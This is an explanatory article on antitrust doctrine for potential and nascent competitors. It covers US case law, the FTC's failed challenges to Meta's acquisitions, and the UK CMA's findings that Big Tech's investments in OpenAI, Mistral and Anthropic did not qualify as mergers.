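# Potential and nascent competition in antitrust reviews of Big Tech's AI investments

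## How can a merger harm competition that does not yet exist?

Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, protects rivalry between firms. Merger control is the branch under which public authorities review and sometimes block one company's purchase of another. Most of this work concerns firms that already sell competing products. A smaller and more disputed part concerns possible future rivals. A potential competitor is a firm outside a market that could plausibly enter it. A nascent competitor is a young firm whose unproven product could become a serious threat to an incumbent, a firm already established in the market.

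The ideas of potential and nascent competition gained importance when the largest technology companies began investing in artificial intelligence (AI) start-ups. Authorities examined Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, and the stakes that Amazon and Google took in Anthropic. They faced two separate questions: whether they had the power to review a deal as a merger, and whether the deal removed or weakened a future rival. Much of the doctrine on the second question is American, and courts developed it in cases involving the beer and banking industries.

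In the US, Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars a company from buying another's shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to monopolize a market, which includes keeping a monopoly by means other than competing well.

Neither Section 7 of the Clayton Act nor Section 2 of the Sherman Act fits a future rival well. Merger cases under Section 7 usually start from market shares, and a firm that has not entered a market has none. Section 7 covers mergers that "may" substantially lessen competition, so the government need not prove that harm is certain. But the Supreme Court has held that the section deals with probabilities, not "ephemeral possibilities", and the competition an unproven start-up might bring is often more than an ephemeral possibility but less than a probability. Section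 2 applies only to firms that have monopoly power or come dangerously close to it. Even then, the government must connect the firm's conduct to the survival of its monopoly, which is hard to do if the start-up might have failed anyway.

### Actual and perceived potential competition

In 1965 Falstaff, the fourth-largest brewer in the United States, bought Narragansett, the largest seller of beer in New England with about 20% of the market. Falstaff sold no beer there, so the number of competitors stayed the same. The trial judge dismissed the government's case because Falstaff's managers had consistently refused to enter New England except by buying an established brewery. The Supreme Court majority sent the case back in *United States v. Falstaff Brewing Corp* (1973), holding that the judge should also have considered whether Falstaff already influenced New England's brewers from outside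 the market, whatever its managers intended. If "rational beer merchants" thought Falstaff might well build a brewery there, they had a reason to keep prices down, and the purchase removed that reason.

This is the theory of perceived potential competition. The Supreme Court's *United States v. Marine Bancorporation* (1974) laid out its elements a year later:

1. The target's market is substantially concentrated, with a few dominant firms that move in parallel and can set price and output between them. In a market that already works competitively, an outsider's presence changes nothing.
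2. The buyer has the characteristics, capabilities and economic incentive that make firms in the market see it as likely to enter *de novo*, that is, by building its own business there.
3. The buyer's presence at the edge of the market "in fact tempered" the behavior of the firms inside.

The third element is the hardest to prove. In *Falstaff* the majority accepted circumstantial evidence, though Justice Marshall objected that the government had offered "not a scrap" of evidence for such an effect. In *Marine Bancorporation* the government's only hard evidence was a memorandum that an officer of the buying bank had written a decade before the merger, and the Court found it insufficient.

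The theory of actual potential competition concerns only the future. It holds that the buyer would otherwise have entered the market independently, adding a competitor. The Supreme Court named two preconditions for this theory. The buyer must have a feasible way to enter other than the deal, and that alternative must offer a substantial likelihood of making the market less concentrated or bringing other significant competitive benefits. The case concerned a large Seattle bank that wanted to buy the third-largest bank in Spokane, where three organizations held about 92% of deposits. Washington State law barred the Seattle bank from opening its own branches in Spokane. It could have bought a tiny bank instead, but the law would then have stopped it from adding branches. Another outsider had entered that way in 1964, and eight years later it held 2.2% of deposits.

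So the government lost on the facts, and the Court declined to decide whether the theory would be valid if a plaintiff met both preconditions. It had left the same question open in *Falstaff* and has never answered it.

The government also argued that the Spokane bank might itself have grown into a rival of the big Seattle banks. This argument comes closest to the modern worry about start-ups. The Court dismissed it as "little more than speculation" because the bank had never opened a branch outside its home area in 70 years. Justice White objected in dissent that the majority "dramatically escalates the burden" of proof.

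Lower courts built on that burden. *The Potential for Potential Competition after FTC v. Meta* (Moiseyev, Williams and Hardesty, 2023) found that only one federal appeals court has fully endorsed the actual potential competition theory, and that most courts require entry to be at least more likely than not. One appeals court demanded "clear proof". After the mid-1980s, the government litigated no such merger case until 2015, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to stop Steris, a sterilization company, from buying Synergy. Synergy had spent years preparing to enter the US market, with approvals from senior management, but the judge believed Synergy's testimony that it would have dropped the project because the returns were too low. In the 2023 case over Meta's purchase of Within, the judge required the likelihood of entry to be "noticeably greater than fifty percent".

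An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, attributes this record to courts that required the government to prove exactly how a firm would have entered the market. It argues that high concentration, scarce entry and a buyer that could have entered on its own should be enough. That standard would ease the government's burden in cases about a rich and capable buyer, but it would help less in cases about a small target whose capabilities nobody can yet measure.

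### Nascent threats in *United States v. Microsoft*

The test under Section 2 is looser, but it applies only to monopolists. In the 1990s Microsoft held a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java programming language could not replace Windows, but Microsoft feared that they would evolve into substitutes and acted to contain them. The D.C. Circuit (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its monopoly, without requiring proof that either product would have become a real alternative to Windows. It asked whether the conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to Microsoft's continued monopoly power, and whether the two products were reasonably seen as nascent threats when Microsoft acted. The judges reasoned that a stricter test would let monopolists "squash nascent, albeit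 unproven, competitors at will".

The same judges applied a stricter test to a second claim, that Microsoft had also tried to monopolize browsers. That claim required a "dangerous probability" of success, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it because the plaintiffs had neither defined a browser market nor shown barriers to entering it. The lenient test applied only where the government had already proved both a monopoly and anticompetitive conduct. Microsoft had also excluded its rivals through contracts and product design rather than buying them. Buying a company is not wrongful in itself, so a court cannot simply apply the lenient test to acquisitions.

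In *Nascent Competitors* (2020), the law professors Scott Hemphill and Tim Wu propose prohibiting anticompetitive conduct, including acquisitions, that is reasonably capable of contributing significantly to an incumbent's market power, even if the target's future is uncertain. They see Section 7 as most useful where the young firm already has a presence in the incumbent's market, and Section 2 as an effective tool against an incumbent with monopoly power. One of their examples is Illumina, which had at least 80% of the market for DNA sequencing machines when it tried to buy PacBio, a company with a different and improving technique.

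One economic argument is that authorities should weight the probability of a harm by its size. *Uncertain Harms* (Hemphill, 2020) gives the example of a 20% chance of losing $1 billion in consumer benefits. The expected loss is $200 million, but a court that asks only whether the harm is probable counts it as zero. Courts already reason this way about some patent settlements in which a drug maker pays a generic producer to stay off the market. Such a deal can harm consumers even if the generic producer would probably have lost in court. Requiring proof that harm is probable also gives incumbents a reason to buy early, when less can be proved about the target.

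This approach is weak because nobody can observe the probability that the target would have become a rival, and almost any purchase by a dominant firm carries some small chance of removing one. Hemphill and Wu propose looking for signs of an anticompetitive plan: internal messages, a pattern of buying young rivals, or a price that makes sense only if the buyer is paying to avoid competition. They would also let authorities wait and sue after the deal, when more evidence is available.

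### An invented example

Suppose an incumbent earns a monopoly profit of 100. If a rival appears, each of the two firms earns 35. A start-up has a 10% chance of becoming that rival and is worth nothing otherwise. (All the numbers are made up.)

- On its own, the start-up is worth 10% of 35, which is 3.5.
- Without a deal, the incumbent expects 90% of 100 plus 10% of 35, which is 93.5.
- If it buys the start-up and shuts it down, it keeps 100. Removing the threat is therefore worth 6.5.

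Any price between 3.5 and 6.5 leaves both sides of the deal better off, though customers lose. Both sides can gain because one monopolist earns more (100) than two competitors earn together (70). This hardly depends on the chance being 10%. If it were 1%, the two values would be 0.35 and 0.65, and the incumbent would still offer the higher price.

A court that asks whether the start-up would more likely than not have become a rival will allow the purchase, because the 10% chance is below the 50% threshold. If the incumbent bought ten such start-ups with independent prospects, it would win all ten cases, even though the chance that at least one would have become a rival is about 65%. The example also shows why Hemphill and Wu treat overpayment as evidence, because a buyer with no monopoly to protect would offer at most 3.5.

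### Killer and reverse killer acquisitions

A killer acquisition is a purchase made to shut down the target's competing project. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for such deals in the drug industry, where researchers can track whether each project's development continued. Using data on more than 16,000 projects from more than 4,000 companies, they compared acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs, meaning they targeted the same disease with the same mechanism of action, with otherwise similar acquired projects that did not. The overlapping projects were almost 23% less likely to continue after the purchase, according to a summary in Microeconomic Insights. The effect was stronger when the buyer faced weak competition or had a long time left on its patent.

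From this, Cunningham and colleagues estimate conservatively that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. The suspect deals also bunched just below the thresholds for antitrust scrutiny. A company may drop a duplicate project simply to save money, but that alone does not explain the bunching. The finding is strong evidence that the practice exists, though it also implies that more than nine in ten of the acquisitions were something else. The percentage does not carry over to software, where a buyer can absorb a product without leaving any comparable record.

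In 2020 the economists Cristina Caffarra, Gregory Crawford and Tommaso Valletti described a "reverse killer acquisition", in which the buyer keeps the target's product and drops its own competing project. The same logic applies to an old case, Procter & Gamble's purchase of Clorox. Procter & Gamble made a full line of household chemicals except bleach, and the FTC believed it had the interest and resources to develop its own. Once it bought Clorox, as ProMarket recounts, it had no reason to. This kind of harm is easy to miss because the start-up survives and may even thrive, while the lost competitor is a project inside the buyer that outsiders may never have heard of.

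### Would blocking buyouts starve start-ups?

The main objection is that investors fund start-ups partly in the hope of selling them, so blocking sales will reduce funding. In the invented example, if founding the start-up costs 4, investors will fund it when they can sell it to the incumbent for 5, but not when a blocked sale leaves them with an expected 3.5. The public's loss is less clear, since the incumbent in that example would have bought the start-up only to close it. The public does lose when the incumbent would have used the technology.

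Hemphill and Wu accept that acquisitions draw capital into innovation, but they think critics of their rule exaggerate the danger to this investment. The rule would discourage purchases only by the firm or firms most threatened by the start-up, so other buyers could still bid. This is a fair answer when other buyers value the start-up as highly as the threatened firms do, but in the example they do not.

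The evidence on how acquisitions affect investment in start-ups is mixed. Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov compared countries and US states and found that venture capital investment rises after laws make takeovers easier and falls after laws make them harder. Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found that after large acquisitions by Google and Facebook, investment fell in start-ups resembling the target. This is consistent with the idea of a "kill zone" around dominant technology firms, in which start-ups cannot raise money. Neither study measures the effect of the narrow rule that Hemphill and Wu propose. Letina (2024) observes in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* that authorities hardly ever challenge start-up acquisitions, so there is little experience of a stricter policy to study.

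### The 2023 Merger Guidelines

The FTC and the Department of Justice, which share merger enforcement in the United States, adopted much of this thinking in their December 2023 Merger Guidelines. The guidelines explain how the agencies judge mergers but do not bind courts. Guideline 4 covers the loss of a potential entrant in a concentrated market. For actual potential competition, the agencies look for a "reasonable probability" that the company would enter by means other than the merger, starting with objective evidence such as its size, resources and incentives. They then apply the second *Marine Bancorporation* precondition. For perceived potential competition, they ask whether firms in the market could reasonably see the company as a potential entrant with a "likely influence" on competition. That standard comes from *Falstaff* and is easier to satisfy than "in fact tempered". Guideline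 6 covers dominant firms that buy nascent threats.

The agencies confirmed on February 18, 2025, after the administration that wrote the Guidelines had left office, that they remained in effect (WilmerHale, *Here to Stay*, 2025). In a memo quoted in Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025), the FTC chairman called them largely a restatement of earlier guidelines and case law, and kept them until the agencies adopt revisions. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, but according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) it concerns collaborations among competitors, not mergers. As of early December 2026, they appear to have issued no replacement. Quillian and Nabili (2025), in *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, point out that it is still unclear how far judges will follow the newer theories.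 On actual potential competition, the agencies still rely on a theory that the Supreme Court has twice declined to endorse.

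## Why did the US cases over Instagram, WhatsApp and Within fail?

### The purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 for about $1 billion and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion. Critics treat these purchases as the standard example of a dominant firm buying its future rivals. Instagram had launched two years earlier and earned nothing, but it was a fast-growing social network built for phones, and Facebook still made little money on phones. WhatsApp offered only messaging, but the FTC later argued that Facebook feared WhatsApp would build its own social network, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

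Facebook's internal messages strengthened the critics' case. In early 2012 its finance chief asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, why Facebook would buy a company like Instagram, and suggested several reasons. Zuckerberg agreed that one purpose was to "neutralize a potential competitor" and added that Facebook could also use the product to improve its own service. Within the hour he wrote again that he had not meant that Facebook would buy companies to stop them from competing.

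The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favors strong enforcement, treats the first email as evidence of both motive and monopoly power. It argues that a firm without such power would gain little by paying billions to remove one or two potential entrants, because many other competitors would remain. This argument depends on the assumption that Facebook paid to remove a rival, but Instagram proved to be worth far more than $1 billion as a business.

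The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and let both proceed without publishing its reasons, but European authorities explained theirs. In 2012 the UK's Office of Fair Trading found that Instagram had several rivals among photo apps and was not especially well placed to compete with Facebook for advertising in the short run. In 2014 the European Commission found that WhatsApp and Facebook's Messenger were not close competitors, partly because many people used both.

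Meta replies that its own investment made the apps successful. It has added features to Instagram continually since 2012, but Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom testified that Zuckerberg had starved the app of resources because he saw it as a threat to Facebook. Instagram's growth cannot settle the dispute, because one would expect it whether Facebook had bought a formidable rival or turned a small app into a very large one.

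### A monopoly at the time of judgment

The FTC sued in December 2020 under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, alleging that Meta had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because the FTC had alleged too little about monopoly power. He accepted an amended complaint in 2022 and held a six-week trial in the spring of 2025. On November 18, 2025, he ruled for Meta because the FTC had not proved that Meta had a monopoly, so he never decided whether the acquisitions had harmed competition. WhatsApp dropped out of the analysis because both sides agreed that it was outside the market in dispute.

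Boasberg held that the FTC had to show that Meta was a monopolist in 2025. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act allows the agency to go to federal court when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and he held that the agency must prove a current or imminent violation to win a permanent injunction. He accepted that the market the FTC described may have existed in 2012, 2014 and even 2020, when the agency sued.

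### Did TikTok and YouTube belong in the market?

The FTC said Meta dominated "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. It included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe in this market. Meta wanted TikTok and YouTube included as well.

Courts usually settle such disputes with the hypothetical monopolist test. They imagine one firm controlling a group of products and ask whether it would gain by raising prices, typically by 5%, above the competitive level. If too many customers would switch to other products, the market must be wider than that group. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Boasberg asked instead whether their owner would gain by making them about 5% worse, for instance by adding advertisements.

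Facebook and Instagram had changed a great deal by the time of the trial. Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, largely short ones that an algorithm had picked from strangers' posts. Meta had added this short-video format, called Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021 to compete with TikTok, which entered the United States in 2018. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024.

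Boasberg gave most weight to an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List tracked the phone use of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, which reduced their time on the app by about two-thirds. He scored each other app by dividing its share of the freed time by its share of the person's phone time before the experiment, so an app that received only its usual share would score 1. Among people paid to avoid Facebook, Instagram scored 4, TikTok 2.7, YouTube 2.1 and Snapchat 1.9. Among those paid to avoid Instagram, TikTok scored 2.7, YouTube 2.5, Facebook 2.4 and Snapchat 2.1. On this measure, TikTok and YouTube, which the FTC left out of the market, were closer substitutes than Snapchat, which it included.

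Bans and outages pointed the same way:

| Event | What users did |
|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 (90 minutes) | Time on Facebook rose 7%. |
| India's TikTok ban, from 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook was up more than 60% and time on Instagram 150%. In a weighted average of similar countries, Facebook time was flat and Instagram time rose about 25%. |
| Meta outage, October 2021 (several hours) | TikTok gained the most time, followed by YouTube. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok. |
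| TikTok shutdown in the US, January 2025 (about half a day) | Instagram use rose 58% to 72%, and Facebook use 10% to 12%. |

This is good evidence that the apps compete for time, but it does not measure what users would do if Facebook became 5% worse. Boasberg acknowledged this but relied on the consistency of the results, and noted that the FTC had offered no substitution data of its own. The American Antitrust Institute objects that he drew the market too widely by relying on temporary changes far larger than 5%. It also argues that Meta could compete with TikTok in short videos and still hold a monopoly in sharing with friends.

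The FTC's expert, Scott Hemphill, raised a related problem, known as the Cellophane fallacy. If a monopolist already charges too much, some customers will turn to poor substitutes, and the market will look more competitive than it is. Boasberg found the objection weak because the supposed overcharge consisted mainly of ads, and Facebook users who saw no ads spent only 7% more time on the app. Hemphill's work on nascent competitors helped shape the theory behind such cases. Boasberg doubted his objectivity because he had urged the authorities to sue Facebook before the FTC hired him, but answered his arguments on their merits.

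Meta had about 30% of the time users spent in the market when TikTok and YouTube were included, far too little for a monopoly. Judge Boasberg considered including YouTube debatable, so he also calculated Meta's share without it. Meta then had 54% of time spent, 59% of monthly users and 62% of daily users, based on Hemphill's figures. There is no fixed threshold for a monopoly, but Boasberg cited a survey of cases, according to which the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power at a share below 75%. Meta's share was also falling. The American Antitrust Institute replies that any share above 50% can support a finding of monopoly.

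The institute and Boasberg draw opposite conclusions from Meta's profits. The institute reasons that if profits stayed high after TikTok arrived, TikTok cannot be much of a constraint on Meta. Boasberg observed that Meta's projected returns rose as its apps moved away from friends' posts, the business it allegedly monopolized. His point weakens the FTC's account, though profits on short videos could have hidden what was happening to the business built on friends' posts.

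### The appeal

The FTC announced its appeal on January 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). It filed its opening brief on May 22. In the brief, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), the agency argues that no other court has required it to prove a violation as of the date of the decision. It says such a rule would leave courts unable to remedy past violations that still cause harm.

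Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the FTC. The Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas* and other states (2026) argues that a court should use the facts at the time of the complaint to decide whether the company broke the law, and then use the facts at the time of the remedy proceedings to choose a remedy. The states point to federal appeals courts that assessed market power this way in private antitrust suits, and warn that Boasberg's rule rewards defendants for delay. A group of economists has filed a separate *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal*.

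*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Meta, relies on the present tense of Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The part of the Act that governs the agency's own administrative proceedings covers a company that "has been or is using" unfair methods. Congress left those words out of Section 13(b), and according to the Chamber it declined in 2021 to add similar language when the FTC asked. The Chamber also fears that no merger would be final if the FTC could break up a company over market conditions that had disappeared. In *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation accuses the agency of "regulator's remorse".

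The Chamber's argument about finality is weaker than its argument from the text, since under the states' approach a court could find that a company had broken the law and still refuse to break it up because the market had changed. The argument from the text is harder for the FTC to answer, though it is less clear that words about when the agency "may bring suit" also set the date for judging the evidence.

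Even if the FTC won on timing, it would still have to prove that Meta was a monopolist in 2020, when TikTok already had about 93 million monthly users in the United States, compared with more than 170 million in early 2025. A court would then have to decide whether buying Instagram and WhatsApp helped preserve that monopoly, a question Boasberg never reached.

Meta responded to the FTC's appeal in August, stressing that few posts in its feeds now come from friends, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC was still pressing its appeal in early October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). As of early December 2026, the D.C. Circuit appears to have neither heard oral argument nor ruled.

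### Meta's purchase of Within

The FTC challenged Meta's purchase of Within before the deal closed. Within made Supernatural, a subscription app that offers coached workouts in virtual reality (VR). When Meta agreed to buy Within in 2021, it sold the leading VR headset and owned Beat Saber, a music game that some people played for exercise, but it had no dedicated fitness app. The FTC sued in July 2022 under Section 7 of the Clayton Act and asked a federal court in California for a preliminary injunction to stop the purchase.

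In the Within deal, the large buyer, Meta, was the potential entrant, and the small target already led its market. The FTC relied on both theories of potential competition. It argued that Meta would have built its own fitness app if it hadn't bought Within, and that the prospect of Meta's entry already restrained existing app makers.

Judge Edward Davila accepted much of the FTC's argument in his 2023 opinion on the Within deal. He agreed that dedicated VR fitness apps formed their own market, which excluded exercise bikes, phone apps and games such as Beat Saber, and that this market was highly concentrated. He also refused Meta's request to reject the theory of actual potential competition outright. But he required a "reasonable probability", noticeably above 50%, that Meta would have entered the market on its own.

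The FTC did not meet that standard. Meta had the money and engineers to build a fitness app, but Davila found that it lacked experience in creating workouts and the studios to film them. Meta was keen on VR fitness, but the evidence did not show that it had a strong incentive to build an app rather than buy one. Some employees had proposed turning Beat Saber into a fitness product with the exercise company Peloton, but Davila was not persuaded that the proposal would have led to a product.

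The claim about perceived potential competition failed too. App makers knew that Meta was large and interested in fitness, but the FTC could not show that the prospect of Meta entering the market had led them to improve their products or hold down prices.

Davila denied the injunction on January 31, 2023. Meta completed the purchase in February, and the FTC dropped its administrative case later that month.

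His findings follow from the record, but a company that decides early to buy its way into a market has little reason to hire trainers, build studios or draw up detailed plans for its own product. The more it prefers an acquisition, the less evidence there will be that it would have entered without one, which makes the standard harder to meet.

### Too early and too late

In the Within case, the FTC had to predict what Meta would do if the court blocked the deal. In the Instagram case, it could use more than a decade of events as evidence, but it had to show that Meta still had a monopoly. By then, TikTok had arrived and Meta had rebuilt its apps in response.

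An earlier suit over Instagram might have avoided the second problem but run into the first. In 2012, Instagram was a small app with no revenue, and the FTC's evidence would have been an email about a potential competitor. The FTC could have argued that Instagram already competed with Facebook, an argument it could not make about Meta in VR fitness. But if the judge had treated Instagram as only a future threat, the agency would have had to prove what a two-year-old company was likely to become.

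The Instagram case also shows a drawback of waiting to sue until after a deal, as Hemphill and Wu would allow. Authorities may learn what the target could have become, but new competitors also enter the market, and under Boasberg's rule a competitor that enters before the verdict can defeat the suit even if the purchase was unlawful at the time. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the ruling, advises companies under investigation to gather evidence that past market shares do not predict future competition. That advice is especially useful to companies in fast-changing markets, where authorities also find it hardest to prove before a deal that a young firm will become a rival.

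## When does a stake in an AI company count as a merger?

In the US cases over Instagram, WhatsApp and Within, the FTC's power to challenge the deals was not in doubt, but proving its case was difficult. The AI deals raised an earlier question. The large technology companies took minority stakes in the leading AI start-ups, often without voting rights, instead of buying them outright. They also signed contracts to supply computing power and distribute the start-ups' products. Merger law applies only when a deal gives one company enough control over another, so authorities first had to decide whether these partnerships were mergers, and most reviews ended at that stage.

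The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its reasoning on four of them. All four involved developers of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses.

### The UK tests

The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if the deal creates a "relevant merger situation". Under the CMA's current guidance, that takes three things:

1. Two businesses come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control is material influence, the ability to influence a company's commercial policy materially, including its strategy, budget or choice of senior managers. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice without a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which generally means more than half the votes.
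2. The deal is large enough by at least one of three measures. The target may have UK turnover above £100 million (£70 million before 2025). The two companies may together supply at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. This is the share of supply test. Under a "hybrid test" added in 2025, it is enough that one company has at least 33% of some category and UK turnover above £350 million, while the other has some connection to the UK.
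3. The deal is recent. Once a deal has closed, the CMA normally has four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation. If the deal was secret, the four months start when the main facts become public or reach the CMA.

The CMA considers the effect on competition only if the stake counts as a merger. It must open an in-depth investigation if it sees a realistic prospect that the merger will substantially lessen competition, and it can act after that investigation if it finds the harm more likely than not. The first standard is easier to meet than the one the FTC had to meet in the Within case.

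The CMA assesses material influence case by case. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes usually has it, because it can block the special resolutions that many major decisions require. The CMA has rarely found material influence in holdings below 15%, and a single board seat is unlikely to be enough without other factors. Contracts can also confer material influence. If a start-up must buy most of a vital input from its investor and cannot easily find another supplier, the investor can threaten to withhold that input. The CMA does not have to show that the investor has ever used its influence.

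When an investor moves up from one level of control to the next, the law can treat this as a new merger with a new four-month period. Gaining more influence within the same level does not create a new merger. Material influence ranges from slight to almost decisive, so an investor that reached that level years ago can gain a great deal of power without giving the CMA another chance to intervene.

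The CMA found that none of the four partnerships qualified:

| Partnership and date of decision | Control | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral, May 2024 | No material influence | Not decided |
| Amazon–Anthropic, September 2024 | Not decided | Too small on turnover and share of supply |
| Google–Anthropic, November 2024 | No material influence | Too small on turnover; share of supply not decided |
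| Microsoft–OpenAI, March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Not decided |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit continued to control. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the subsidiary in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another undisclosed sum in October 2024. The total exceeded $13 billion, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), and made Microsoft the largest investor. Microsoft had only the voting rights that typically protect financial investors, and it had no right to appoint directors. Earlier agreements had let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did.

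Microsoft's contracts gave it more power over OpenAI than its shares did. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power for training models and serving customers, and it held an exclusive license to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI kept the same rights for itself, and the license left out some technology, including any relating to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work).

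On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new AI laboratory. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, and Microsoft publicly offered jobs to all of them. On November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change. The CMA began examining the partnership on December 8 because Microsoft's role in these events suggested that it might have moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control.

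The CMA could examine only that step. Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence since 2019, and the deadline for reviewing that year's $1 billion investment had long passed. According to a footnote in the decision, the CMA had not investigated it because the AI sector was then at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreement with OpenAI, a $10 billion investment that came two months after the launch of ChatGPT. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft probably had material influence already. The new agreement did not change that, so it did not count as a new merger.

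The CMA probably could not have reviewed Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI. OpenAI had no UK sales, so it would have failed the turnover test, and the share of supply test would have been hard to meet. The law lets the CMA treat steps taken within two years as a single merger dated to the last step. That might have allowed it to review the 2019 deal when Microsoft invested again in March 2021, but ChatGPT's release was still more than a year away.

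The CMA concluded from the companies' internal documents that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events of November 2023. The board's reasons for dismissing Altman were unrelated to Microsoft. He might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also put pressure on the board. Microsoft had a say in the new board through Altman, though not a decisive one.

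The evidence about ordinary business pointed more strongly to control. Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. Its hold on computing power had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used it. The published decision omits the details.

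There was also evidence that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. OpenAI agreed to integrate ChatGPT into Apple's devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with that. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. It kept a right of first refusal on new capacity and remained the only supplier for the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. But OpenAI could now obtain other capacity through Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion.

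On March 5, 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not control its policy. The CMA found no change of control, so it had no jurisdiction. It added that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

The decision is limited evidence of who controlled OpenAI in 2023, because the CMA judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025, less than two months after Microsoft had loosened its exclusivity, and did not decide whether the earlier terms had amounted to de facto control. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry opened on March 4 and closed the next day, but the authority had been gathering evidence for 15 months. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the investigation.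 If they did, the investigation made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft and also weakened the case for jurisdiction.

Germany's Federal Cartel Office also concluded that merger control did not apply to Microsoft's cooperation with OpenAI, according to policy analyst Vaithyanathan's *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (2026).

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has taken money and computing power from Amazon and Google. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) covers Amazon's $4 billion investment, made in September 2023 and March 2024. Amazon received notes that could convert into non-voting shares. Its cloud business became Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips and offer its models on Amazon's platform. Amazon also gained the right to consult with and advise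 Anthropic's managers on significant business issues.

The CMA considered that such contracts and consultation rights could contribute to material influence, but it never decided whether they did, because the deal met neither of the UK's jurisdictional tests. Anthropic's UK turnover in the previous financial year was below the £70 million threshold that then applied. For the share of supply test, the CMA tried various categories of goods and services and several ways of measuring them, and found none in which Amazon and Anthropic together reached 25%. A $4 billion investment in a leading AI developer therefore fell outside UK merger control because Anthropic still sold little in the UK. Turnover is a poor guide to the importance of a young company, whose value lies mostly in what it may sell later.

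Google's deal was similar in form. Google held non-voting shares and convertible notes, supplied computing power and distributed Anthropic's models without exclusivity, and had consultation rights of its own. The deal again failed the turnover test, but this time the CMA also ruled on control, finding in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google lacked material influence. Google had no votes or board seat, and its contracts with Anthropic did not require Google's consent for anything. Contacts between the companies were mostly technical, and the CMA found no sign in internal documents that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

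Amazon's presence counted in Google's favor. Anthropic could buy computing power from either company, and other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's, had the same or similar consultation rights. Two rival investors can keep each other in check, but Amazon and Google also develop foundation models that compete with Anthropic's, and they may share an interest in keeping Anthropic from becoming too strong a competitor to either. A test of whether a single investor has influence is not designed to detect such a shared interest.

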